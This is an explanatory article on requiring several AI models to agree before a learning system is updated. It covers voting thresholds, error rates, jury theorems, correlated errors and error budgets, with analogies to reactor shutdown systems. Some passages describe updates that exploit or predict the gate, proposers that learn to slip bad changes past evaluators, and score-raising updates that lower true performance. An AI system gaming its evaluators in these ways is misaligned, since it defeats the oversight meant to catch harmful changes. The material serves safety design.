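# Requiring several models to agree before a learning system is updated

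## How a committee decides whether a learning system changes

Machine-learning systems change many times during development and again after release, and some changes make them worse. One safeguard is to have several models examine each proposed change, and to apply it only if enough of them approve. These models form a committee, and the step at which their decision takes effect is called a gate. How much protection a committee gives depends above all on whether its members make mistakes on different cases. A committee also blocks some changes that would have helped.

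### What training changes

Most current systems are neural networks, which are layers of small computing units with connections between them. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called its weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training improves the network's performance by adjusting the weights whenever the network makes mistakes on examples.

In the simplest kind of training, every example has a label, which is the answer the network should give. For example, an email might be labelled "phishing" because it tries to trick the reader out of money or a password. The training program runs the email through the network, measures the error by comparing the output with the label, and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the error would grow if each weight increased slightly. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the error, replacing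 $w$ with $w - \eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is a small step size. It does the same calculation when the label is wrong, and the network then learns the wrong answer.

Reinforcement learning works without labels. The system produces an output, such as a move in a game or an answer to a question, and receives a score, called the reward. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system's policy is the rule it uses to pick outputs. Each round of training updates the policy and is called a policy step. For chatbots, the score often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to score answers, usually on human preferences. If the reward model overrates some kinds of bad answer, training makes the chatbot more likely to give them.

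### Propose, vote, apply

A new label, a gradient, a policy step and a new set of weights are all updates in the sense that matters here: proposed changes to a learning system. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of programming systems that revise themselves, write the basic loop in one line. If $A_t$ is the system at round $t$ and $\tilde{A}_{t+1}$ the proposed replacement, then

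$$A_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \tilde{A}_{t+1} & \text{if the gate accepts the proposal,} \\ A_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each of the committee's $n$ members examines the proposed update and approves or rejects it, and the update passes if at least $m$ approve. The number $m$ is called the acceptance threshold, and setting $m = n$ requires unanimity. When every member votes, $n - m + 1$ rejections are enough to block the update, so this number is called the veto threshold.

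Suppose a company is training an email filter, and a labelling program proposes the label "phishing" for a message about an overdue invoice with a payment link. Models A and B approve the label, and model C rejects it. If the threshold is two approvals, the company adds the email to the training data as phishing, and training makes the filter more likely to flag similar messages. If the threshold is three, the company leaves the email out, and the filter learns nothing from it.

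If the company doesn't want to waste the message, it can treat the split as an abstention, which means making no decision for lack of agreement, and pass the email to a person. Some designs always involve a person at the last step. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes a plan for a software-security tool in which the improvement loop runs automatically as far as the gate, but a person must approve any new model before it reaches users.

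The labelling program in the example has no vote. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends this separation for lasting updates. If an update alters the evaluators, the paper recommends a stricter separation, in which the update cannot modify or replace the authority that approves it, because otherwise one bad update could disable the check on the next.

The loop can sit at four points in the life of a system:

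- A training label: three models check the label "phishing" before the email joins the training data.
- A gradient: several hospitals each compute a gradient from their own records, and a committee screens the gradients before a server applies them to the shared model.
- A policy step: several reward models score a chatbot's answer, and training reinforces the answer only if enough of the scores are high.
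- A whole new version: a retrained network replaces the current one only if enough evaluating models prefer it.

Accepting a bad new version can do more harm than accepting a wrong label, because the version affects the whole system while the label is one of thousands. But a version gate may run only once a week, while a label gate may have to run millions of times, so a developer can scrutinize each version far more closely than each label.

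### False acceptance and false rejection

A gate can make two kinds of error. If the invoice in the example was genuine, the two-out-of-three gate let a wrong label through, which is a false acceptance. If the email was phishing, the unanimous gate blocked a correct label, which is a false rejection.

Both errors occur with any kind of gate. Two Go programs provide numerical examples, although they tested each update with a match instead of a committee. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program, learned by playing against itself. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), each new network played 400 games against the old one and replaced it only if it won 55 percent. The later program KataGo used a much easier test, requiring at least 100 wins out of 200, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019).

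If the games are independent, a new network exactly as strong as the old one passes the AlphaGo Zero test less than 3 percent of the time and the KataGo test about 53 percent of the time. A stronger network that wins 55 percent of its games against the old one in the long run fails the AlphaGo Zero test almost half the time and the KataGo test only about 7 percent of the time. The stricter AlphaGo Zero test therefore rejects many real improvements in order to keep out networks that are no better.

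AlphaZero, DeepMind's next program, dropped the test and always continued with the newest weights, according to a comparison in *Switchable Lightweight Anti-symmetric Processing (SLAP) with CNN Outspeeds Data Augmentation* (2023). It still reached superhuman strength, so such a test is not always worthwhile. However, Go is forgiving because every finished game has a true winner and later games can correct a bad update, whereas a data set has no similar way to correct a wrong label.

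*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in full generality, no gate can be both sound and complete. A sound gate never approves a change that is not an improvement, and a complete gate never rejects one that is. The proof constructs a program that first runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate approves and well if the gate rejects, so whatever the gate decides about this program is wrong. The result also applies to committees, because several programs and a rule for counting their votes amount to one larger program. The paper also rules out gates that use randomness and err at most a third of the time.

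The theorem applies to updates that can run or predict the gate. An email label can do neither, and for most gates in use the problem is ordinary statistical error. The theorem is more relevant to systems that rewrite their own code. Moser and colleagues also show that the guarantee can be restored by fixing a time limit for each test and using a finite list of proposals. The guarantee then covers only the score on those tests. They construct a chain of updates in which each one raises the test score and lowers the true performance.

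A committee's decision also depends on what its members check. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) that write new rules for themselves after a failure. A single external gate, again not a committee, replayed old cases under each new rule. It rejected 383 rules, of which 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work. A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211. Some of the apparent damage may have been random variation, because each round replayed at most five sessions and the agents do not behave identically from run to run. A committee could make the same mistake if all its members check only whether an update achieves its purpose.

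### Gating and averaging

People usually combine models in an ensemble, where several models each make a prediction. The system outputs the average or the most common prediction, so disagreement among the models doesn't block anything. *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011) cites several papers from 1989 to 1996 that found simple averaging effective.

In the email example, suppose the three models estimate the probability of phishing at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. An ensemble averages these to 0.6 and flags the message without changing any model's weights, so a wrong answer affects only that email. A gate uses the same three estimates to decide whether to update the filter, and a wrong decision affects every later email that resembles this one.

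Averaging can also happen during training, where it is easier to confuse with gating. Suppose ten computers each send in a gradient. Nine of the gradients would move a certain weight by +1, and the tenth, because of a fault or an attack, would move it by −100. The average is −9.1, so the weight moves a long way in the opposite direction to the other nine gradients. A gate that required six of the ten gradients to point in the same direction as the change would have blocked it.

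### The jury theorem and its descendants

The mathematical case for committees is older than computers. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, asked how the reliability of a majority verdict depends on the number of voters. The modern statement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it, concerns a choice between two alternatives, one of them correct, and has two premises. Every voter is right with the same probability $p$, greater than ½, and whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are. Then the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. For $n$ voters it is

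$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If three models are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6 percent of the time. With five such models the figure rises to 94.2 percent, and with seven to 96.7 percent.

Adding two voters to an odd-sized group can change the outcome only if the group was split by a single vote. In that case, the other votes cancel and one deciding vote remains. If each voter is independently right with probability $p$, the new voters correct a wrong majority with probability $(1-p)p^2$, since the deciding vote must be wrong and both of them right. They overturn a right majority with probability $p(1-p)^2$. The first probability is larger exactly when $p$ is above ½, so that is when the two extra voters make the majority more accurate.

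When each model's chance of being right falls below ½, the effect reverses and the committee does worse than any one member. If a phishing email is so well made that each of the three models has only a 30 percent chance of judging it correctly, the majority will be right less than 22 percent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry emphasizes that voters who are right on most questions can still be mostly wrong on misleading ones, where a large majority of them is almost certainly mistaken.

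The size of the margin also indicates how likely the majority is to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) covers the case of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. Their majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall but only 84.5 percent of the time when the vote is 8 to 6, which is one argument for abstaining on narrow votes. Unanimity is better evidence but not proof, because the vote looks the same when every adviser is wrong as when every adviser is right.

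Engineers built the same arithmetic into hardware. The Czechoslovak computer SAPO, which ran from 1957 to 1960, had three arithmetic units that voted on each result, and it repeated the operation if all three disagreed. In 1962 Lyons and Vanderkulk, in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed two-out-of-three voting between copies of a circuit. Their analysis also allowed for faults in the voting circuit itself.

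Copies of a program all contain the same bugs, so majority voting in software requires programs that differ. In N-version programming, as the international standards body IEC defines it, at least three diverse versions of a program run in parallel and a voter selects the majority output. If there is no majority, the whole unit fails. The method is used mainly in aircraft electronics and industrial process control. It assumes that programs which people develop independently will also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

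Machine learning researchers took up the idea around 1990. *Popular Ensemble Methods* credits Hansen and Salamon with a result similar to Condorcet's. They showed that if classifiers err independently, and on average less than half the time on a given example, adding more of them can reduce the expected error on that example to zero. The paper adds that such assumptions "rarely hold in practice", and that researchers therefore worked on producing classifiers that disagree, for instance by training each on a different selection of the data. Most of that work aimed to improve predictions, but two methods from the 1990s used several classifiers to guide training. In co-training, classifiers with different views of the data supply labels for one another, while query by committee uses disagreement among classifiers to choose which examples a person should label.

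### Several models, or one model several times

A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a developer can form a committee from a single model by asking it the same question many times and counting the answers. *CancerGUIDE* (2025), a study of models that recommend cancer treatment, labeled a test set in two ways. One method took the most frequent answer from repeated runs of a single model. The other accepted a label when two or more different models agreed on it, and left out the patient notes on which they disagreed.

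Repeated runs of one model can remove random errors, but not a mistake the model makes nearly every time. On such a question, most runs will agree on the wrong answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training without human labels, likewise notes that agreement among a model's own answers supplies a training signal but "no independent guarantee of correctness". Different models are likely to work better if they make different mistakes. However, the jury theorem requires independent errors, and using models with different names and makers does not ensure this, because many have learned from much the same text.

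*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) contains a case halfway between the two. Its three classifiers identify which speakers in recordings of city council meetings are members of the public. They share an underlying model but receive different inputs, and they are right 84.7, 86.7 and 85.2 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 94.3 percent of the time. The measured figure was 87.7 percent, one point above the best single classifier. The paper describes this as consistent with Condorcet's prediction under weak correlation, but the vote achieved only a small part of the gain that independent errors would have produced.

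## How the voting rule sets the rates of wrong approval and wrong rejection

The jury theorem describes each voter with one number, the chance of being right. Describing a committee member takes two numbers, because a model that rarely objects to good updates may also rarely object to bad ones. Let $a$ be the probability that a member approves a good update, and $b$ the probability that it approves a bad one. If all members share the same $a$ and $b$ and err independently, the committee's rates of wrong approval and wrong rejection depend only on $a$, $b$, the size of the committee and the number of approvals required. Independence is an optimistic assumption. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models carried about as much information as two independent voters.

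### From one member's errors to the committee's

Suppose each of three members independently approves a good update with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.20. Under a unanimity rule, a bad update passes only if all three members approve it, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. A majority rule also accepts the update when exactly two members approve it. Each of the three possible pairs does this with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, which adds 0.096 in total. A majority rule therefore accepts 10.4 percent of bad updates, compared with 0.8 percent under unanimity.

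The same reasoning works for any committee. If each member approves with probability $p$, a particular group of $k$ members approves while the other $n-k$ reject with probability $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such groups, and the update passes for every $k$ from $m$ upwards, so the probability of acceptance is

$$A_{m,n}(p) = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The false acceptance rate is $A_{m,n}(b)$ and the false rejection rate is $1 - A_{m,n}(a)$. Under a unanimous rule, the sum has only one term, $p^n$. With $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.20$, the formula gives the following rates. The last column assumes one proposal in ten is bad.

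| Approvals needed | Good updates accepted | Bad updates accepted | Share of accepted updates that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 95.0% | 20.0% | 2.3% |
| 1 of 3 | 99.99% | 48.8% | 5.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 99.3% | 10.4% | 1.15% |
| 3 of 3 | 85.7% | 0.8% | 0.10% |
| 5 of 9 | 99.997% | 2.0% | 0.22% |
| 7 of 9 | 99.2% | 0.03% | 0.004% |
| 9 of 9 | 63.0% | 0.00005% | 0.00001% |

Raising the threshold without adding members always lowers the acceptance rates for both good and bad updates, but adding members can reduce both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Requiring seven approvals out of nine lets through almost as many good updates as requiring two out of three, and only about one bad update in 3,000. But if all nine must approve, the committee rejects 37 percent of good updates, because each member has its own 5 percent chance of blocking one, and the chance that none of them does is 0.95⁹,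 or about 0.63.

As a committee grows, the fraction of members who approve settles close to 95 percent for good updates and 20 percent for bad ones. Any fixed threshold between those two values will therefore separate good updates from bad almost perfectly once the committee is large enough. Unanimity requires 100 percent, which is above both values, so a large committee that must be unanimous rejects nearly every update. A simple majority works well here because 50 percent lies between the two values, but it works badly when members approve most bad updates.

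*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) had six language models judge 492 database queries and tested every possible committee of one to six members, requiring a unanimous vote to accept a query. Two or three strong judges were enough to block a substantial fraction of the bad queries while accepting most of the good ones, and each further judge added another chance of a veto. The paper scored each committee by the share of good queries it accepted minus the share of bad ones it accepted. In the 0.95/0.20 example, that score is 0.75 for one member, 0.86 for two unanimous members, 0.85 for three and 0.63 for nine.

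### How many of the accepted updates are bad

A developer usually cares most about which updates end up in the system, and that depends on how many of the proposals are bad as well as on the committee. If 100 of 1,000 proposed updates are bad, a single judge accepts 855 good updates and 20 bad ones, so 2.3 percent of the accepted updates are bad. A majority of three accepts about 893 good and 10 bad, or 1.15 percent bad. Unanimity accepts 772 good and, on average, 0.8 bad, or 0.1 percent bad. Compared with the majority rule, unanimity rejects about ten more bad updates but also 122 more good ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad update does much more harm than a good one does good.

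If $\pi$ is the share of proposals that are bad, the share of accepted updates that are bad is

$$\frac{\pi A_{m,n}(b)}{\pi A_{m,n}(b) + (1-\pi) A_{m,n}(a)}.$$

Now suppose that 90 percent of the proposals are bad, as they might be if a program generates them by trying random edits. With the same members, 49 percent of the updates that pass a majority vote and 7.7 percent of those that pass a unanimous vote are bad. So a developer who has tested a gate on careful human proposals can't assume that the share of bad updates among those it approves will be as low when an automated system makes the proposals.

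A narrow vote is weaker evidence than a unanimous one. In the example, each approval multiplies the odds that an update is good by $a/b$ = 4.75, and each rejection divides them by $(1-b)/(1-a)$ = 16. A vote of two to one in favour therefore multiplies the odds by 4.75²/16, or about 1.4. If 10 percent of all proposals are bad, 7.3 percent of those that pass two to one are also bad, so the developer learns very little from such a vote. If the committee abstained on two-to-one approvals, a person would have to review about 13 percent of all proposals.

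*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) found a similar weakness in a panel of language models that judged whether code was correct. The panel rejected 7.5 percent of correct code when the vote was clearer and 33.7 percent when it was nearly tied. Its rate of accepting incorrect code rose less steeply, from 39.1 to 53.6 percent. The formula for $A_{m,n}$ doesn't capture this pattern because it assumes that no good update is harder to judge than another good one, and no bad update harder than another bad one.

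### Proposing again after a rejection

Systems that improve themselves can make proposals for as long as they run. If the committee accepts a bad update with probability $f$ and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $N$ bad proposals passes is

$$1 - (1-f)^N.$$

When all three members must agree, the probability $f$ of a false acceptance is 0.008 per attempt, so the probability of at least one false acceptance over 100 attempts is about 55 percent. Under a majority rule, that probability reaches 67 percent after ten attempts.

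Attempts are roughly independent if each proposal is new, or if the members' votes vary at random from one run to the next. If the members always give the same answer to the same update, resubmitting it doesn't change the result. A proposing system that learns from its rejections can do better than chance by searching for the kinds of bad update that the members tend to miss.

Retrying raises the share of bad updates further when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a system works on equal numbers of easy tasks, where 90 percent of its proposals are good, and hard tasks, where 1 percent are. Three members must approve each proposal unanimously, and as before, each approves a good proposal with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.20. After one attempt at each task, almost all accepted updates come from the easy tasks, and only 1.1 percent are bad. If the system instead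 retries every task until a proposal passes, hard tasks supply half of the accepted updates. Nearly half of those are bad, so the overall share of bad updates rises to 24 percent.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this effect in programming problems. Language models wrote solutions until one passed a small set of tests, and a much larger set then showed whether that solution was correct. The rate of wrong solutions rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy problems within a few tries and mostly hard ones remained. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even ignoring the computation used. With a large enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. The rate of wrong solutions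 rose steeply for some models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, and gradually for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

The gate in those experiments was a set of tests rather than a committee, but any gate that sometimes accepts bad work has the same problem. The problem also affects training directly, because developers of reasoning models often build training data by generating many answers and keeping those that pass a check. Stroebl and colleagues warn that an imperfect check lets wrong examples into the data.

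One remedy is to fix a total allowance for error in advance and spend part of it on each attempt. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, developed this idea for systems that modify themselves. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test against the current version. If $\delta$ is the total allowance, attempt number $k$ may have a false acceptance probability of at most

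$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

Since $1/[k(k+1)]$ equals $1/k - 1/(k+1)$, successive terms cancel when added, and the levels add up to less than $\delta$ however long the system runs. The probability that at least one of several errors happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of ever accepting an update that is not an improvement stays below $\delta$, even if the attempts are not independent. Failed attempts count towards $k$, and restarting the system must not reset the counter.

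A committee could follow this schedule by becoming stricter over time. With $\delta$ = 5 percent, the first two levels are 2.5 and 0.83 percent, and a unanimous vote of three members meets both. The third attempt requires 0.42 percent, which takes a fourth member, and the sixth requires 0.12 percent, which takes a fifth. Five unanimous members are enough through the twelfth attempt, but they accept only 77 percent of good updates. Requiring seven approvals out of nine would also be enough through the twelfth attempt and would accept 99 percent of good updates, but each attempt would need nine evaluations.

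Wu and colleagues tested their method, which uses a single evaluator rather than a committee, on a program that adjusts the settings of a numerical calculation. A quick screening test alone let through at least one non-improving change in 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs. With the error budget, this happened in none of the runs, but the method needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. An ordinary test that allowed a 5 percent error on each attempt did equally well here with slightly fewer evaluations.

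In a separate set of simulations, errors occurred in 3 to 4 percent of runs with the ordinary test and at most 0.2 percent with the budget. Almost all the errors the budget prevented were approvals of changes that had no effect, and approvals of harmful changes were extremely rare under either method. The budget also blocked more real improvements. In one setting it accepted 5.03 beneficial updates per run, compared with 5.36 for the ordinary test. By the tenth attempt, it required such strong evidence that the test detected a small improvement only 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 28.7 percent at the ordinary 5 percent level.

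The guarantee also requires that the error rate on each attempt be below the level set for that attempt, for the specific update the system chooses to propose. An average over past proposals doesn't establish this if the proposing system has learned to exploit the evaluator. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on the same budget and adds a correction for the way an accepted change can alter the system's operating conditions. Its design abstains when the evidence is doubtful and keeps the current version once the budget is exhausted. According to Wu and colleagues, Sengupta doesn't prove that the whole combination is safe.

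### Two-out-of-three voting in industrial safety

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants and reactors have long dealt with the same two errors. Several sensors monitor a quantity such as the pressure in a vessel, and the system stops the plant if enough of them indicate danger. Engineers call it a dangerous failure when the system doesn't act in an emergency, and a spurious trip when it stops the plant for no reason. Stopping the plant corresponds to blocking an update, so a dangerous failure corresponds to a false acceptance and a spurious trip to a false rejection.

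*Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a paper by the safety consultancy Kenexis, calculates both error rates for four common arrangements of identical sensors. The spurious trip rates are relative to that of a single sensor.

| Votes needed to stop the plant | Equivalent gate | Chance of failing in an emergency | Relative rate of spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | One judge | 3.3% | 1 |
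| 1 of 2 | Both must approve | 0.14% | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | One approval is enough | 6.6% | About 1/1,550 |
| 2 of 3 | Two of three must approve | 0.43% | About 1/520 |

With two sensors, a designer can reduce either error only by doubling the other. Adding a third sensor can reduce both, so two-out-of-three voting is popular in plants that need high safety and cannot tolerate frequent false alarms. Lundteigen and Rausand give the general rule in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*. If $k$ of $n$ sensors must vote to stop the plant, the system still works when up to $n-k$ sensors fail to report an emergency, and it tolerates false alarms from up to $k-1$. These two limits add up to $n-1$, so for a fixed $n$, raising $k$ by one lets the system tolerate one more false alarm but one fewer failure to report.

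Two-out-of-three voting helps sensors much more than it helps the models in the earlier example. If each member errs with a small probability $p$, two of three err together with a probability of roughly $3p^2$. Voting therefore reduces an error rate of one in a thousand to about three in a million, but it only about halves an error rate of 0.20, to 0.104. Kenexis' figures assume that sensors fail independently. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, adds a term for faults that affect all the sensors at once. If 1 percent of false alarms came from such faults, the two-out-of-three system would have about six times as many spurious trips as Kenexis calculates.

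Spurious trips can also make a plant less safe. Ye points out that operators who lose trust in a shutdown system may bypass it, and that every unnecessary restart gives people another chance to make a mistake. Similarly, if a training gate rejects too many good updates, a team under pressure may be tempted to lower the threshold or switch the gate off.

### Judges that approve too readily

Language models are often much worse at spotting bad work than the members in the 0.95/0.20 example. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write comments to help students correct 366 faulty Python programs from high-school assignments, then had all 14 judge whether the comments were valid. Human experts had labelled every comment from six of the models, and about 7.5 percent of those comments were invalid. Some of the invalid comments gave incorrect advice, and others referred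 to code that was not in the student's program.

According to the revised version of December 2025, most judges approved over 96 percent of the valid comments (their true positive rate) but typically rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid ones (their true negative rate). In the notation above, $a$ was above 0.96 and $b$ above 0.75. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true negative rate, 53.5 percent, but also the lowest true positive rate, 83.8 percent. Because so few comments were invalid, a judge that approved everything would have been right more than 92 percent of the time.

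A majority vote is a poor rule for such judges because one half no longer lies between $b$ and $a$. If 14 independent judges each approved 80 percent of invalid comments, a majority of at least eight would approve almost 99 percent of those comments. The actual majority vote did somewhat better, rejecting 19.2 percent of the invalid comments, because the judges tended to object to the same ones.

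The odds calculation shows why a minority should be able to block. For a judge with $a$ = 0.96 and $b$ = 0.80, an approval multiplies the odds that a comment is valid by only 1.2, while a rejection divides them by 5. One rejection therefore outweighs eight approvals. If the judges were independent and 7.5 percent of comments were invalid, three rejections among 14 votes would be enough to make a comment more likely invalid than valid.

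Jain and colleagues tried such a rule, which they call a minority veto, and found that a veto threshold of four worked best. They measured how accurately each rule estimated the share of a model's comments that were valid, and reported the largest error among the six models with human labels. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points. A majority of eight out of 14 was off by 14.8 points, or 4.8 after the researchers repaired missing and badly formatted votes. With the repaired votes, the veto by four was off by 2.8 points. An appendix reports an error of 4.4 points for the veto on held-out models with the unrepaired votes.

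This estimate can be nearly correct even when individual verdicts are wrong. The veto rule accepted 95.5 percent of valid comments but rejected only 30.9 percent of invalid ones. If 925 of 1,000 comments were valid, it would wrongly reject 42 valid comments and wrongly accept 52 invalid ones. These errors nearly cancel, so the rule would estimate that 93.5 percent of the comments are valid, when the true figure is 92.5 percent. If the rule were used to filter training data, however, it would let most of the invalid comments through, and they would make up 5.5 percent of the accepted data, compared with 7.5 percent without a filter.

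Even the strictest threshold, approval by all 14 judges, would have missed 26 percent of the invalid comments (29 percent according to a figure caption), because no judge objected to them. If each judge had independently caught 20 percent of the invalid comments, only about 4 percent would have been approved by all 14. The strictest threshold would also have approved only about 58 percent of the valid comments.

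The researchers needed human labels to find out that four was the best veto threshold. Without labels, a developer doesn't know $a$ or $b$ and can't tell whether a majority rule is reasonable or hopeless. Jain and colleagues also used the labels in another way, by estimating each judge's bias and correcting for it. If a share $g$ of a model's comments is valid, and a judge has true positive rate $v^+$ and true negative rate $v^-$, the share that the judge approves should be

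$$P = g\,v^+ + (1-g)(1-v^-).$$

Suppose a judge with $v^+$ = 0.96 and $v^-$ = 0.25 approves 94 percent of a model's comments. Solving for $g$ gives 0.905, so the model is noticeably worse than the judge's approvals suggest. Because the judge is so lenient, an error of one point in the approval rate changes the estimate of $g$ by almost five points. Jain and colleagues therefore fitted the equation to all 196 pairs of judge and comment-writing model at once, using the human labels to anchor the fit.

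Without labelled data, the regression was off by as much as 15.8 points. Labels for one model's comments made it as accurate as the best voting rule, and with labels for five models, its largest error on the sixth was 1.2 points. The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it judges, which may not hold for a new model that makes unfamiliar mistakes. It also corrects only the total and can't identify which comments are wrong, so it can't help decide whether to accept a single training label. It is better suited to a version gate, where a developer wants to know whether a new model produces more valid answers than the old one.

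### Missing votes

Models don't always return a usable vote. In the study by Jain and colleagues, 9.7 percent of votes were missing, often because a judge misquoted the comment, gave the wrong line number or returned an invented label such as "partially valid". They repaired many of these by matching similar text and standardizing the labels, which left 3.5 percent missing. The repair reduced the majority rule's error by 10 points. Switching from the repaired majority to the veto reduced it by only another 2.

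The majority rule was so sensitive to missing votes because it counted approvals, so a missing vote had the same effect as a rejection, whereas the veto rule counted rejections, so a missing vote had the same effect as an approval. When all 14 judges vote, a veto by four is equivalent to requiring 11 approvals. But if ten judges approve, one rejects and three return no usable vote, the comment fails the 11-approval requirement and passes the veto. Treating missing votes as approvals did little harm in this data set, where more than nine comments in ten were valid.

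Counting missing votes as approvals would be riskier in a gate that faces many bad proposals. Suppose a committee requires all three members to approve an update, and each member approves 95 percent of good updates and 20 percent of bad ones when it answers, but fails to answer 10 percent of the time. If missing votes count as rejections, the committee accepts only 62.5 percent of good updates, down from 85.7 percent when every member answers. If they count as approvals, it accepts 87.1 percent of good updates, but the false acceptance rate rises from 0.8 to 2.2 percent. An update that causes the members to crash or produce unreadable output would also pass automatically if missing votes counted as approvals.

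Nuclear engineers face the same choice whenever they take a sensor channel out of service for testing. *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that in a two-out-of-three system they set the channel under test to "tripped", as if it were reporting danger. An alarm from either of the other two then shuts down the reactor, which is safe but makes a false shutdown more likely. Reactors with a fourth channel avoid this. They normally shut down on two votes out of four, and during a test the engineers leave the tested channel out of the count, so the other three work as a two-out-of-three system.

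A committee of models could use a spare member in the same way, requiring three approvals out of four, or two out of three when one model fails to answer. With the models in the example, the rate of wrong approval would rise from 2.7 to 10.4 percent whenever a vote was missing. If the committee still required three approvals, that rate would instead fall to 0.8 percent, but the committee would reject 14 percent of good updates.

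## Why models agree on the same mistakes

If three members each approve 20 percent of bad updates and err independently, all three approve the same bad update only 0.8 percent of the time. Now suppose that 5 percent of bad updates look right to every member, perhaps because all the models learned the same false fact. Mistakes that several members make on the same case are common errors. To keep each member's overall rate at 20 percent, let it approve 15.8 percent of the other bad updates (0.15 divided by 0.95), independently of the others. The rate of unanimous false acceptance is then

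$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.158^3 \approx 0.054.$$

| Approvals needed | Bad updates accepted, independent errors | Bad updates accepted, 5% fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 11.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.00005% | 5.0% |

The share of bad updates that a majority of three approves hardly changes, because it was already high. The strict rules lose most of their advantage, and adding more members of the same kind can't bring the share below 5 percent. A developer who tests the members one at a time won't notice any of this, since each approves 20 percent of bad updates in both columns.

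### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of independence used people instead of models. In a study published in 1986, Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students at two American universities and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same mistake from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

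Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision of the task. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Students from both universities made the same mistakes, and in a questionnaire they named largely the same parts of the task as the hardest.

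Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the programmers had worked too casually and that 200 tests were too few. They also argued that their own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that none of those experiments had tested for independence. They added that a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities had tested for it and also found dependence. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on the NASA team, which makes this confirmation more convincing than the rest of the argument.

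The reply also reports that voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 7 in 10,000 to 4 in 100,000. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million. Knight and Leveson claimed only that reliability estimates based on independence could be far too optimistic, not that the method was useless.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Twenty-three models wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Having the programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

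That average combines two very different groups of trios. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed, so the rest must have failed about 416 times each. A trio can fail only on an input where at least two programs fail, and there were 429 such inputs. Voting therefore removed almost none of the shared failures in almost a third of the trios, and these trios did slightly worse than the average single program. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous.

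### Shared difficulty

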